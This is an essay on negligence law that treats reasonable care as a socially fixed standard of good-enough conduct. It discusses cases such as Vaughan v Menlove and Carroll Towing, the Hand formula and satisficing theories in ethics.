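# Reasonable Care in Law as a Socially Fixed Standard of Good-Enough Conduct

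## What negligence law requires and why it is a threshold

Negligence is the civil wrong of harming someone by failing to take the care that the law requires. It belongs to tort law, under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury for compensation. In countries whose law descends from English common law, such lawsuits are usually based on negligence, whether they concern road accidents or falls in shops. The law requires reasonable care, which is the care that a reasonable person, an imagined careful person, would take in the same circumstances. This is less than the greatest possible care. CALI's *Introduction to Negligence*, a chapter of an open American casebook, gives the usual reason, which is that people who had to pay for every harm they caused might give up many useful activities that carry some risk. Courts therefore have to decide in each case how much care was enough.

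### The elements of a claim

In American law, injured people bear their own losses by default, as *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025) explains. To shift a loss onto someone else, the claimant (the person suing) must generally prove four elements: the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward the claimant (duty of care), the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care (breach), the breach caused the injury (causation), and the claimant suffered an injury of a kind the law recognizes (damage).

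Of these elements, only breach concerns the level of care, as the 1970s English case Ward v Tesco Stores illustrates. May Ward slipped on pink yoghurt in a Liverpool supermarket. The damage was her injury, which would have been the same whether Tesco had been careful or careless. Duty was hardly in doubt. Courts settle duty for whole classes of people and activities, as Geistfeld (2011) explains in *The Principle of Misalignment*, and a shop owes a duty to its customers however well or badly it sweeps. Causation depended on whether proper care would have prevented the fall. Breach depended on how often a supermarket has to sweep and how quickly it has to find a spill.

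According to Deka Chambers' *Ward v Tesco Stores revisited* (2023), a barristers' review of the case, the store had 30 to 35 staff on duty and about ten spills a week. Staff brushed the floor five or six times a day and stood guard over any spill they noticed, but Tesco could not say when anyone had last cleaned the floor before Ward fell. The Court of Appeal found for her by two to one. The majority thought that such accidents do not ordinarily happen where staff deal with spills promptly, so Tesco had to explain the accident, and it had no explanation. Lord Justice Ormerod dissented because a customer might have knocked the pot off the shelf moments earlier, in which case no reasonable system would have prevented the fall. His objection is about causation, since it would hold even if Tesco had swept far too rarely. In practice, breach and causation are hard to separate here, because how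 long a spill has been on the floor bears on both.

The required level of care also depends on the setting. In another case that Deka Chambers reviews, both sides accepted that staff in a busy cruise ship restaurant should remove spills almost instantly. In an office block where spills were nearly unheard of, the court thought it "absurd" to expect a standing instruction to look out for them. When a customer slipped on rainwater in a takeaway on a wet night, Lady Justice Hale observed that nobody could mop up the water as it came in on people's shoes. The only real solution was to close the shop, which would certainly have prevented the fall. The law did not require that, because a shopkeeper has to close only if customers cannot otherwise be reasonably safe.

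### A standard, and the people who apply it

Reasonable care is a standard rather than a rule. A rule such as a speed limit fixes in advance what drivers must do, and anyone with a speedometer can check compliance. With a standard, the law specifies the quality that conduct must have, and somebody has to work out, usually after an accident, what that quality required in the circumstances. For example, whether it was reasonable to take a bend at 40 miles an hour depends on the bend, the weather and the driver's reason for hurrying.

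A case from Tacoma, Washington, reprinted by CALI, involves both kinds of norm. A driver failed to make a sharp turn onto a bridge, went through the guardrail and fell some 35 feet. The city argued that a posted speed of 10 miles an hour was ample warning. The driver answered that the sign gave no notice of ice, and that years of impacts had worn the curb down from 10 or 12 inches to 3 or 4. In 1968 the state's supreme court held that a jury should decide whether the warnings and barriers were adequate. The city had relied on a 1928 decision in which the same court threw out a jury's award of $2,500 to a couple whose car had broken through a bridge railing, largely because railings strong enough to stop a fast car were impractical and ruinously expensive. The later court left that holding in place for fast cars, but it declined to treat forty-year-old views about engineering and cost as authoritative.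 No one had amended the law in the meantime, because the content of "reasonable" can change as the facts change. That makes a standard very convenient, but it also makes it hard for people to know beforehand exactly what the standard requires.

In American courts, the judge typically decides whether a duty existed, and the jury decides whether it was breached, unless reasonable minds could not differ on the evidence. Jurors get little guidance on how to decide. Under the Wisconsin instruction reproduced in CALI's *Negligence*, another chapter of the casebook, ordinary care is the care a reasonable person would use in similar circumstances, and a person falls short by doing something a reasonable person would recognize as creating an unreasonable risk. The instruction attaches no number or procedure to either phrase. According to Jaeger, the official justification for using a jury is that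 several minds are better than one and that jurors bring the values of their community. In England, judges sitting alone now decide nearly all such claims, so community values influence the decision much less directly.

Whoever decides a negligence case knows that somebody got hurt. Simons notes in *Negligence* (1999) that people, even doctors, rate a decision as riskier when they hear that it ended badly. But the legal question is whether the conduct was acceptable given what the actor could have known beforehand. If hindsight inflates the perceived risk, defendants may face a somewhat stricter standard than the one in the jury instruction.

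### Good enough, according to whom?

Satisficing means settling on an option that passes some threshold, whether or not it is the best. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to describe how people and firms actually choose, and in the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote applied it to ethics. Consequentialism, the view that the outcomes of acts determine whether they are right, usually requires people to do whatever has the best outcome available. Slote proposed a satisficing version, in which an act can be right because its outcome is good enough, even if the agent could have brought about a better one. On this view, a hotel manager who gives a stranded family the first suitable room, without searching for the best one available, has done nothing wrong.

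The proposal appeals to anyone who finds maximizing too demanding, but it needs a threshold, and the idea of "good enough" doesn't supply one. It leaves open whether the threshold is a fixed amount of good or a share of the best available, and whether it falls when the better option would require a great sacrifice from the agent. It also matters who sets the threshold, because the duty hardly binds anybody if each agent may set his own.

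Negligence law looks like a working example of a standard of good-enough conduct. Courts and juries set the standard, so defendants cannot choose their own. A defendant who meets it has satisfied the duty, even if he could have done better. Under the general American rule, the duty applies to people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others, which leaves out a passer-by who sees a stranger drowning. Ordinary morality may well require an easy rescue, but, as Simons (2024) notes, the common law recognizes no such duty. There are exceptions, including for parents and lifeguards. Still, a legal system that required people to do the best they could would hardly leave easy rescues optional.

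But the legal threshold matches Slote's only loosely. His applies to outcomes and the legal one applies to care, so a driver can meet the legal standard and still kill a child, or breach it without hitting anyone. More seriously, a threshold can be set anywhere, including at the optimum. Suppose the line for sweeping a shop floor falls where one more sweep would cost more than the accidents it prevented. The shopkeeper would still pass or fail, and would still owe nothing above the line, yet the law would require the best available balance of costs and benefits. So the threshold form of the duty does little to show that the law requires only good-enough conduct. That depends on how courts and juries locate the line.

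Simons's essay compares two drivers. Amy speeds to the hospital with a child she reasonably believes needs emergency care. Beatrice speeds to a business meeting because she reasonably believes that missing it could delay a health delivery system and lead to several deaths. Beatrice's trip has the greater expected benefit, yet most people would excuse Amy and not her. Simons concludes that judgments of negligence balance several kinds of value against one another rather than simply adding up benefits. This is a reason to doubt the maximizing account, but it doesn't establish the satisficing one, because on his view calling someone negligent means that, all things considered, they should have acted differently.

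### Zipursky on the two uses of "reasonable"

Part of the difficulty is that the word "reasonable" is ambiguous, as Zipursky (2015) finds when surveying its uses across American law in *Reasonableness In and Out of Negligence Law*. Lawyers can use it in an optimizing sense, to pick out a single correct point, as when a statute requires a regulator to set "the just and reasonable rate". They can also use it to mark off a range of acceptable options. Twelve dollars is a reasonable price for a large pizza, and presumably so is eleven. The natural opposite in this second sense is "excessive". Competition law uses this sense when it forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade and leaves most business agreements alone. So does the review of jury verdicts, where a judge who would have decided the other way must let the verdict stand unless no reasonable jury could have reached it.

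For the shop, the two uses of "reasonable" give different results only when it sweeps less than the optimum. Suppose the balance of costs and benefits favors seven sweeps a day. A shop that sweeps eight times is safe from liability on either reading, because nobody sues over extra sweeping. A shop that sweeps six times has breached its duty if "reasonable" means the optimum, but may well have met it if "reasonable" means a range. Verdicts rarely reveal which reading the jury used, because juries do not state how many sweeps they would have accepted.

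Richard Posner, a judge and economic theorist of law, is the best-known defender of the optimizing reading of negligence. He built it on the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Zipursky rejects both that reading and the milder, more widespread idea that negligence is about running an unreasonable level of risk. He defines breach by reference to a kind of person, so that someone is negligent if they fail to use the ordinary care that a reasonably prudent person would use. He calls his view the "moderation and mutuality" conception of reasonableness. Moderation is the everyday sense of "reasonable", the opposite of extreme or excessive, so a reasonable person is neither heedless of others nor endlessly cautious on their behalf. Mutuality means that people owe this care to one another, each giving what they may expect in return. Zipursky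 objects, among other things, that the Hand formula demands too much when read as a duty.

Keating (2015), in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, a published reply, shares the commitment to mutuality and the dislike of Posner's economics, but worries about "ordinary care". If due care is whatever people ordinarily do, a court has no basis for condemning a careless practice that everyone follows. Keating wants the test to be the care that people can justify. The objection seems right about the word "ordinary", but it doesn't undermine the idea of a range of acceptable care, since justification could fix the outer edge of a range as well as a point. It does expose a gap, however. Telling a juror to imagine a moderate person who takes others seriously gives real guidance about attitude, but much less about how many times a day that person sweeps the floor.

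### Escaping liability, acting permissibly and acting well

A defendant who wins in court has not necessarily behaved acceptably. In April 2026 the Supreme Court of Texas ended the claim of Marissa Peterson, who had slipped on a puddle in the toy aisle of an H-E-B grocery store. No employee had walked the aisle for about two hours, according to a summary by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, *Supreme Court of Texas Reaffirms Strict Constructive‑Notice Standard in Slip‑and‑Fall Cases* (2026). The store won because Peterson could not show how long the puddle had been there, so the court did not decide whether two hours between inspections was good enough. In the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Whitaker v. Meijer Inc* (2024), the judges were willing to assume that the shop had a duty to inspect its floors very often, but the claim still failed because the claimant conceded that the liquid could have spilled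 seconds before she fell. Similarly, a driver who takes a blind bend too fast but is lucky enough to meet nobody has driven negligently and owes nothing.

Having to pay compensation also does not prove misconduct, because strict liability, which applies to certain activities, makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Being willing to pay does not make careless conduct permissible either. Geistfeld stresses that nobody may treat reasonable care and compensation as alternatives and choose the cheaper. Compensation cannot help a claimant who has died, and a defendant who chooses to pay instead of taking reasonable care may face punitive damages or even prosecution.

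Conduct that meets the standard of care is permissible under negligence law, but not necessarily morally permissible. Simons (2024) suggests that morality might require a person to apologize for harm caused without fault, and to take modest steps to make up for it, even where there is good reason for the law not to order full compensation. This is partly because legal rules are subject to constraints that don't apply to moral rules, or that apply to them differently. Legal rules have to be public, clear and consistently applied, and they are backed by state coercion. A bystander who lets a stranger drown in shallow water is therefore safe from a negligence claim, but has done something terrible on most moral views. Acting well can also mean doing more than the law requires, and more than most people would think morality requires, as when a bystander swims through a dangerous current to reach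 the same stranger.

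## The haystack case and the reasonable person

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a case about a burnt haystack, the defendant asked an English court for something close to the right to set his own threshold of care. Lawyers commonly treat the case as the first appearance of the reasonable person in negligence law.

### Menlove's honest best

Menlove had built a large rick of hay near the edge of his land in Shropshire. Badly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire on its own. People disagreed about whether this hay would, given its condition, but they warned Menlove repeatedly over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when advised to take the rick down, he said that "he would chance it". He did make a chimney through the hay as a precaution. The rick caught fire anyway, and according to the law report, the chimney may have been the cause. The flames spread to Menlove's own barn and stables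 and then destroyed two cottages belonging to Vaughan, who valued them at £500.

The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to show the reasonable caution of a prudent man, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyer asked for a new trial. He argued that the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, because Menlove should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". This argument had some precedent in disputes over bills of exchange, which merchants passed from hand to hand as a means of payment. Courts had for a time asked whether the person who took the bill had been as careful as a prudent man, but had recently gone back to asking whether he had been honest. The lawyer could also quote the trial judge, who had said in one of those disputes that he never could understand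 what the prudent-man test meant.

Chief Justice Tindal rejected the argument. He said that people's judgment varies infinitely, so liability based on it would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". He kept the rule requiring the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence", and answered the complaint that this was too vague by pointing out that juries had always managed to apply it.

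Tindal mainly objects that Menlove's test would be unworkable, but "Did he honestly do his best?" is an intelligible question, and courts were already asking it about bills of exchange. The test is a bad one for neighbors, though, because they could not know before a fire how much care to expect. It's also doubtful that Menlove would have passed it. One of the judges took his remark about chancing it to show that he had his insurance in mind. Low intelligence does not explain why a man who understands a warning would gamble because an insurer will cover his own loss. The case gave negligence law its objective standard, meaning one that does not vary with the defendant's own judgment, although its facts hardly required one.

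### An ordinary year's frost

The phrase "reasonable man", which Tindal never used, appears in the classic definition of negligence from the Court of Exchequer's *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co* (1856). The company's water main had a fire plug in the street, a wooden stopper that people could pull out to get water, which had worked well for 25 years. In January 1855 one of the most severe frosts on record set in. Ice formed around the plug, and in late February water escaped from the main and forced its way through the ground into Blyth's house. A jury found for Blyth, but the appeal judges held that there had been nothing for a jury to decide.

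Baron Alderson, one of the judges, defined negligence as failing to do what a reasonable man would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable man would not do. The reasonable man follows "those considerations which ordinarily regulate the conduct of human affairs". Alderson thought such a man prepares for the temperatures of ordinary years, as the company had done. His colleague Baron Martin added that a stricter rule would make the company an insurer.

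This looks like a good-enough standard, because the company won even though it had not taken an easy precaution. Blyth's lawyer said that a scientific man could have foreseen the accident, and that the company's workers had seen the ice and could easily have removed it. But Baron Bramwell noted that the cause was so obscure that nobody discovered it until many months later. If the company had no reason to think that clearing the ice would prevent a flood, someone weighing costs against benefits would have excused it too. When Blyth's lawyer relied on Menlove's haystack case, Bramwell replied that Menlove had received repeated warnings, in an exchange reproduced by Alexi, a legal research company.

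### Which differences between people count

In practice, courts adjust the standard for some people. Simons imagines a six-year-old who knocks over a passer-by during a game of tag. Courts generally compare such a child with a careful child of the same age and experience, and a person with a physical disability with a careful person who has that disability. Baker and Parameswaran (2023), in *Reasonableness*, describe an American case about a sixteen-year-old camp counselor who was stranded on a chairlift when a ski resort shut it down for the night. She jumped because she believed she must not spend the night alone with the young man beside her. The court took her age, education and beliefs into account and found that she had not been careless of her own safety. Courts have refused to make the same allowance for mental disability, which they consider easier to fake, though better diagnosis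 has made that argument less persuasive.

Inexperience does not lower the standard either. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver, Mrs. Weston, mounted the curb and hit a lamp post, injuring her instructor. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a qualified driver, but halved the instructor's compensation because he was partly at fault. According to PolyU's summary, *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)*, Lord Denning said that civil law makes no excuse for a learner. Lord Justice Megaw preferred the certainty of a general standard to "the vagaries of a fluctuating standard". Tindal had made much the same argument when he objected to a standard that would vary like the length of each person's foot.

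A better reason than certainty for a uniform standard is that a pedestrian needs the same protection whoever is driving. In a 1938 prosecution of another learner, the magistrates found that he had shown all the skill one could expect from someone so new to driving. The Lord Chief Justice allowed an appeal against their decision. He said, in a passage that the trade magazine Commercial Motor quotes, that the standard was "fixed in relation to the safety of other users of the highway". A learner can therefore do everything in her power and still breach her duty, so a finding of negligence may be very weak evidence of how hard she tried.

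Greater skill can count against a defendant. Section 12 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats skills or knowledge beyond what most people have as circumstances to consider in judging whether someone was reasonably careful. In *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin applied this to a man who had driven semi-trailer trucks for 31 years and collided with a car at an intersection. A retired driving instructor testified that an empty trailer, like the one the man was pulling, takes longer to stop, and that truckers should cut their speed by a third on wet pavement, which the driver had not done. The jury put 65 percent of the fault on him. He argued that the trial judge had imposed a heightened standard by telling jurors to consider what licensed semi-truck drivers know. The Supreme Court disagreed, because ordinary care includes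 using the knowledge one has.

According to a textbook that the court quoted, a judge may tell jurors that a reasonable person uses any special knowledge he has, but not that the law holds him to a higher standard. The distinction makes little practical difference to a driver with special knowledge, who must still take precautions that a less knowledgeable driver could omit without fault. Not all American courts go this far. In Fredericks v. Castora, which Baker and Parameswaran discuss, the court refused to expect more of professional truck drivers than of other drivers.

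### An average person or an ideal one

These adjustments make it hard to say whom the reasonable person represents. He can't be the average member of the public, who wouldn't know how to stop a semi-trailer in the rain. Williams (1961), in *The Law of Negligence*, called him a phantom, "a personification of the court's social judgment". Williams thought courts would do better to discuss their values directly. Talking about what a reasonable man does sounds like reporting a fact, but the question is how people ought to behave.

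In *The Reasonable Person*, Miller and Perry (2012) distinguish positive definitions of the reasonable person, which are based on facts about what people do or consider acceptable, from normative definitions, which are based on an ethical commitment such as maximizing welfare or securing equal freedom. They argue that only normative definitions are logically acceptable, but do not say which one courts should adopt.

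One difficulty for positive definitions is that people's opinions do not always combine into a coherent view. Suppose a driver was negligent if he took a bend too fast and his errand was no excuse. Ann believes both parts of the charge, Ben only the first, and Cara only the second. Two of the three accept each part, but only Ann thinks the driver was negligent, so the majority's opinions contradict one another. Miller, in *The "Reasonable Man" and other legal standards*, starts from a proof by Rubinstein that no method of combining views can satisfy several attractive conditions at once unless it lets one person dictate the result. Miller then changes the model and finds a method that meets a basic set of conditions. Under this method, which he calls the union rule, conduct is negligent only if every juror thinks so.

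These results depend on which conditions one insists on. On their own, they support a more modest conclusion than Miller and Perry's: a court can't derive a standard from public opinion without first choosing how to combine the opinions. That choice is itself a value judgment, so the standard has a normative element either way. Tobia (2018) defends a hybrid view in which the reasonable is partly what is common and partly what is good.

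### Gardner's justified person

Gardner, in *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person*, gives a normative answer with almost no content of its own. His reasonable person is the justified person, someone who acts, believes or feels as he does for reasons that no opposing reasons defeat. Gardner argues that this figure sets only one standard at a time and may fall short on others, so he need not be the impossible paragon mocked by the humorist A. P. Herbert, who always looks where he is going and never makes an excessive demand even of his ox. In criminal cases about people who broke the law under threat, for example, the reasonable person's fear is justified, though giving in to the threat often is not.

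Several options can be justified at once. English courts will overturn certain decisions by public authorities only if no reasonable authority could have made them. On Gardner's reading, this rule lets an authority choose among justified decisions, including ones the judges would not have chosen, but does not permit it to make mistakes. Similarly, a supermarket might be able to justify sweeping its floor either six or seven times a day.

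Gardner's account does not necessarily support the satisficing view of negligence, because he does not claim that there will always be a range of reasonable options. If utilitarians are right that the balance of reasons usually favors a single option, the reasonable person takes that option. For Gardner, the reasonable person stands for whatever the correct account of justification turns out to be. Zipursky, by contrast, builds moderation into the figure. If Gardner is right, analyzing the reasonable person cannot settle whether negligence law demands the optimum, because the answer depends on which reasons the judge or jury counts and how they weigh them.

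Gardner argues that such an empty figure is useful because it lets courts leave decisions to standards outside the law. Any rule covers some cases that it shouldn't and misses some that it should. Where too many different considerations matter, courts leave a gap in the rule, and a judge or jury fills it with those outside standards, which is a fairly literal form of social fixing. Lawyers classify the result as a finding of fact, so it decides the case without binding later courts. To make the results easier to predict, judges add bits of law, such as the rule about learner drivers, or the rule that a householder who does his own small carpentry jobs must work as well as a reasonably competent carpenter.

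Leaving the question to jurors also creates a problem for them. By considerations that "ordinarily" regulate human affairs, Alderson could have meant those that apply apart from the law or those that people typically follow. A juror who thinks her neighbors are too relaxed about some danger will reach a different verdict depending on which reading she adopts. *The Criminal Jury, Moral Judgments, and Political Representation* raises the same difficulty in criminal law, using the example of a juror who rejects her community's majority view of how parents may discipline their children.

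### A common standard for strangers

Sometimes the juror has a good reason to go along with her neighbors. Several rules may be equally defensible, and it may matter much more that everyone follows the same one than which one it is. Baker and Parameswaran model this idea mathematically with a motorist and a pedestrian. Each knows their own burden of taking care but not the other's. Baker and Parameswaran assume that the court knows both burdens, to rule out the usual explanation of a common standard, that courts cannot easily measure people's abilities.

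In the simplest version, the danger depends only on whoever takes less care, so taking more care than the other person achieves nothing. Suppose the court required care in proportion to ability. A little more care from someone whose cost of care is c would help only if the other person was taking more still, which would mean that the other person had a lower cost. If G(c) is the share of people with costs below c, the effective cost of care is c/G(c). For the most able people, G(c) is close to zero, so the effective cost is enormous. Almost everyone they meet will be less careful than they are, so it would be pointless to demand the most care from them.

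The paper's best arrangement is the one with the lowest total cost of accidents and precautions. It holds everyone whose costs are below a cutoff to a common standard, and gives people above the cutoff a lower standard that fits their own costs. The cutoff is twice the average cost among the people below it, or ĉ = 2E[c | c < ĉ]. In one example, costs run from 1 to 10 and become steadily rarer as they rise. The cutoff is then 7, and about one person in nine gets a lower standard. With costs distributed this way, everybody gets the same standard if the highest cost is less than four times the lowest.

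This matches much of the law, including the allowances for children and the refusal to ask more of professional drivers in Fredericks, though Section 12 of the Restatement fits less well. It also complicates the question of maximizing. Able drivers in the model may skip precautions that would cost them very little, so for them the standard is merely good enough. But the court sets that standard by minimizing total costs.

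The model does not explain the haystack case very well, even though Baker and Parameswaran use that case to illustrate it. Coordination matters when both sides can take precautions, but Vaughan's tenants could do little about a rick on someone else's land. Where only one person's care matters, the model sets the best level by that person's own cost of taking care, which would have favored Menlove. Weston's instructor knew that she was a learner and did not have to guess at her ability, yet the court still applied the general standard. A remark by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, which Baker and Parameswaran quote, seems to fit such cases better. He wrote in 1881 that a man may be clumsy from birth, but "his slips are no less troublesome to his neighbors".

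Gardner accepts the coordination argument only within limits, which he illustrates with sexual consent. One society might expect people to ask in words, while another relies on unspoken signals as long as nobody objects. If both rules worked well, a juror could reasonably apply the local one. Gardner chose this example because he expects many readers to protest that one of the rules is plainly unjust. Once a juror thinks the prevailing rule is wrong, the fact that it is widely shared no longer settles whether she should apply it.

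### Playing boys and playing girls

The legal scholar Mayo Moran found an injustice of this kind in how courts treat children. In *Rethinking the Reasonable Person* (2003), she reports that courts often excuse boys who did something they knew to be dangerous, on the grounds that a boy may reasonably give in to temptation. They routinely reject girls' claims, even when the girl's conduct seems much less dangerous, and they rarely seem to consider that a girl might have been tempted too. Elizabeth Handsley, another critic whom Gardner quotes, suspects that renaming the "reasonable man" the "reasonable person" merely hid the male norm.

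The coordination argument does not help here. If everybody expects boys to be reckless and girls to be sensible, adults can easily adjust their own precautions to that expectation. The shared standard would coordinate behavior but still be unfair to girls.

Gardner does not dispute the pattern, but he replies that the reasonable person can't set a male standard because he sets no particular standard. Courts leave the question to judges and jurors, so the resulting standards are only as good as those people's own. He calls this both the genius and the peril of the device. He seems right about where the prejudice comes from, but that does not clear the device of blame. Because the reasons behind a finding of fact do not become law, a court that excuses a tempted boy creates no rule that a tempted girl could rely on in the next case. The prejudice is also harder to see and challenge than it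 would be in a written rule that excused only boys.

Moran wants to reconstruct the standard radically, but she regards an objective standard as essential. Going back to Menlove's test would do little for the girls, since a boy who only had to do his own honest best could plead temptation even more easily.

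## The barge case and the cost-benefit formula

Gardner's reasonable person does whatever the balance of reasons favors, so a court still has to decide what to weigh. The American judge Learned Hand gave an answer that can be written as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeal in the Second Circuit about a barge that sank in New York harbor.

### The absent bargee

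The barge, the Anna C, belonged to the Conners Company and carried flour for the US government. In January 1944 she lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside her. A tug called the Carroll came to fetch a barge from the next pier, and its crew had to cast off a line that joined the two groups. A deckhand and a harbormaster first checked the Anna C's mooring and adjusted it until they were satisfied. The tug had backed off about 75 feet when the mooring gave way. Wind and tide carried all six barges downriver until the Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat if their crews had known she was leaking. But the bargee, the man who looked after her, had gone ashore at five the previous afternoon and was still away 21 hours later.

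The court held the tug's owner and the company that had chartered it responsible for the careless mooring. It then considered whether Conners should bear part of its own loss because nobody was aboard. Hand separated the damage from the collision from the loss caused by the sinking. Conners could recover the collision damage in full, because the two men would have ignored any protest from a bargee. But a bargee could have gone below, found the leak and called the tugs. If his absence was a fault, Conners would have to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

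Earlier decisions gave no clear guidance. The same court had blamed a bargee who went ashore for breakfast, but had excused a barge whose bargee was away from nine in the morning until half past one. Hand thought there could be no general rule, because the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Liability depended on whether B was less than L multiplied by P (B < PL).

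Hand did not put numbers into his formula. He noted that tugs were constantly moving barges in and out, that the January days were short and that the war had everyone in a hurry, all of which made an accident more likely. On the other side, he wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that it was fair to require a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse. Hand took this bargee's made-up story as evidence that he had no excuse. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, and thought the custom of the harbor might settle it.

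The remark about the prison is odd, as Perry (2023) points out in *Harmful Precautions*, because it concerns the burden on the bargee, while the court was judging the owner, who could presumably have hired a second man. Hand's definition of P is also slightly odd. He defined it as the chance that the barge would break away, although he had just found that a bargee could not have changed that chance, only how much damage followed. The value of a precaution is therefore the expected loss it removes, which may be much less than the whole of PL.

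### From one precaution to the next

Suppose a precaution costs B and eliminates a chance P of a loss L. Without the precaution, the expected loss is PL, which is the average loss over many such occasions. With it, the only cost is B, so the precaution lowers the total cost exactly when B < PL. Most precautions remove only part of a danger. If the chance falls from P₀ to P₁, the precaution reduces the expected loss by (P₀ − P₁)L, and the test becomes B < (P₀ − P₁)L.

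A hypothetical barge case shows how this works with several levels of care. With nobody aboard, there is a 10 percent chance of a loss of 10,000. A part-time attendant costs 300 and cuts the chance to 4 percent. Full-time attendance costs another 500 and cuts it to 2 percent.

| Attendance | Cost of attendance | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
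| Part-time | 300 | 4% | 400 | 700 |
| Full-time | 800 | 2% | 200 | 1,000 |

The first step costs 300 and saves 600, so an owner who omits it is negligent. The second step costs 500 and saves only 200, so an owner may omit it. Due care therefore requires only part-time attendance, where the total cost is lowest.

It is important to weigh the cost of each step against the loss that step prevents. Full-time attendance costs 800 and reduces the expected loss by 800, from 1,000 to 200, but the first 300 spent achieves most of that reduction. Someone who read Hand's inequality literally might instead compare the 800 with the original expected loss of 1,000 and wrongly conclude that the owner had to pay for full-time attendance.

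Simons (2007), in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Tradeoffs*, states the formula in marginal form: people should take a precaution if, but only if, its marginal cost is less than its marginal benefit. If care can vary smoothly, let B(x) be the cost of an amount of care x, and P(x) the remaining chance of a loss L. The total cost, B(x) + P(x)L, is lowest when B′(x) = −P′(x)L, so the last bit of care costs as much as it saves. This assumes that extra care becomes steadily less worthwhile. If it doesn't, someone who stops at the first step that costs more than it saves may miss a later one that is worthwhile. For example, an alarm bell is useless on an empty barge but may be well worth buying once there is someone to hear it.

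The claimant names a precaution that the defendant omitted, and the court normally asks whether it was worth taking rather than searching for the lowest point itself. A defendant can't know in advance which precaution a future claimant will name, so the only way to be safe from liability under the formula is to take every precaution that is worth its cost.

### Is due care a maximizing duty?

Posner, then a law professor, made the formula famous in a 1972 article. He wrote that Hand's formula "was an attempt to make explicit the standard that the courts had long applied" (quoted in Perry). In Posner's view, the purpose of negligence law is to maximize wealth, which he measures by what people are willing to pay. According to Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, Posner asks whether the victim would have paid more to avoid the injury than the injurer would have paid to avoid the burden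 of taking care, which makes the reasonable person little more than a distraction.

If Posner is right, the line always falls at the optimum, as it does in the table, and due care is a maximizing duty, at least for precautions.

The qualification matters because the duty covers only a small part of what people do. In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that negligence law controls how carefully people carry on an activity but generally not how much of it they do. Suppose each trip earns the barge owner 600 before the cost of attendance, and the losses in the table fall on other people's vessels. An owner who pays 300 for a part-time attendant has taken due care, keeps the other 300 and makes the trip. But the trip leaves other people with an expected loss of 400, which is 100 more than the owner gains. Under strict liability the owner would pay for that loss too, and so would not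 make the trip.

Gilles notes that the formula can be extended to treat "don't make the trip" as a precaution, and that the first Restatement of Torts (1934) seemed to cover such choices in its test of whether an act's risk outweighed its utility. In practice, claimants complain far more often about an omitted precaution than about the activity itself. One likely reason is that a court can estimate the cost of an attendant much more easily than it can judge how many barge trips are worth making. So barge owners are free to sail too often, but this doesn't show that courts think excessive sailing is good enough. Economists tend to see this freedom as a defect of negligence law and a reason to consider strict liability.

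The freedom not to help others, even when a rescue would be easy, looks more like a matter of principle. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, points out that the law also gives some leeway to people who attempt a rescue. Unless the attempt was foolhardy, a court will not usually blame an injured rescuer for taking a risk that was greater than her chance of success, even though a duty to maximize would have ruled out the attempt.

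Even for precautions, the usual version of the test can require more than the optimum. Perry imagines a bus taking doctors to a hospital at fifty miles an hour. Slowing to thirty would cost the driver $50 and save pedestrians $500 in expected harm, but it would also delay the doctors, at a cost of about $480 in lost medical services. The full cost of slowing down is $530, so the bus should keep going at fifty. But courts have usually compared the harm only with the defendant's own burden, which would make the driver negligent. Perry wants courts to include foreseeable costs to other people because he thinks the point of the formula is efficiency.

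On Posner's reading, due care is therefore a maximizing duty with a narrow scope. It requires barge owners to choose the best precautions against the risks they create, but places almost no limits on whether they own barges or what they do with the profits. A maximizing consequentialist would extend the duty to those decisions too.

### Precautions that cost nothing

The formula also has an advantage over some satisficing theories. In 2006 the philosopher Ben Bradley objected that satisficing consequentialism lets people prevent good outcomes gratuitously. Suppose a hotel's booking system is about to give a stranded family the best free room, and the manager overrides it to put them in a merely adequate one. Nobody benefits. If an adequate outcome is good enough, the manager has acted rightly, which is hard to believe. The manager in Slote's example at least avoided the effort of looking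 for something better.

Hand's formula lets people fall short of the safest available conduct only when safer conduct would impose some burden. If a precaution imposes no burden, B is zero, which is less than any positive expected loss. A bargee who is already aboard, sees water coming in and can't be bothered to shout to the tug alongside therefore has no excuse, however small the danger to others, provided the risk is real and he could have foreseen it.

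This reply to Bradley covers only risks that people create. A merchant who throws spare flour into the harbor, when he could just as easily give it to a hungry family on the pier, gratuitously prevents some good. His conduct may be appalling, but it breaches no duty of care under negligence law.

A more lenient test than the formula would also escape the objection, even though it would not require the optimum. Suppose a court found a breach only if B < kPL, where PL is the expected loss that the precaution removes and k is one third. The barge owner would no longer have to pay for a part-time attendant, since 300 is more than a third of 600. He could leave the total cost at 1,000 when 700 was available, so the duty would no longer be a maximizing one. He would still have to take every free precaution, because zero is less than a third of any positive loss. A standard of care can therefore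 permit less than the best without permitting pointless danger, provided that the only excuse for falling short is the cost of doing better. A court could also set k above one, and some English decisions about small risks have given cost less weight than Hand did.

### Do courts use the formula?

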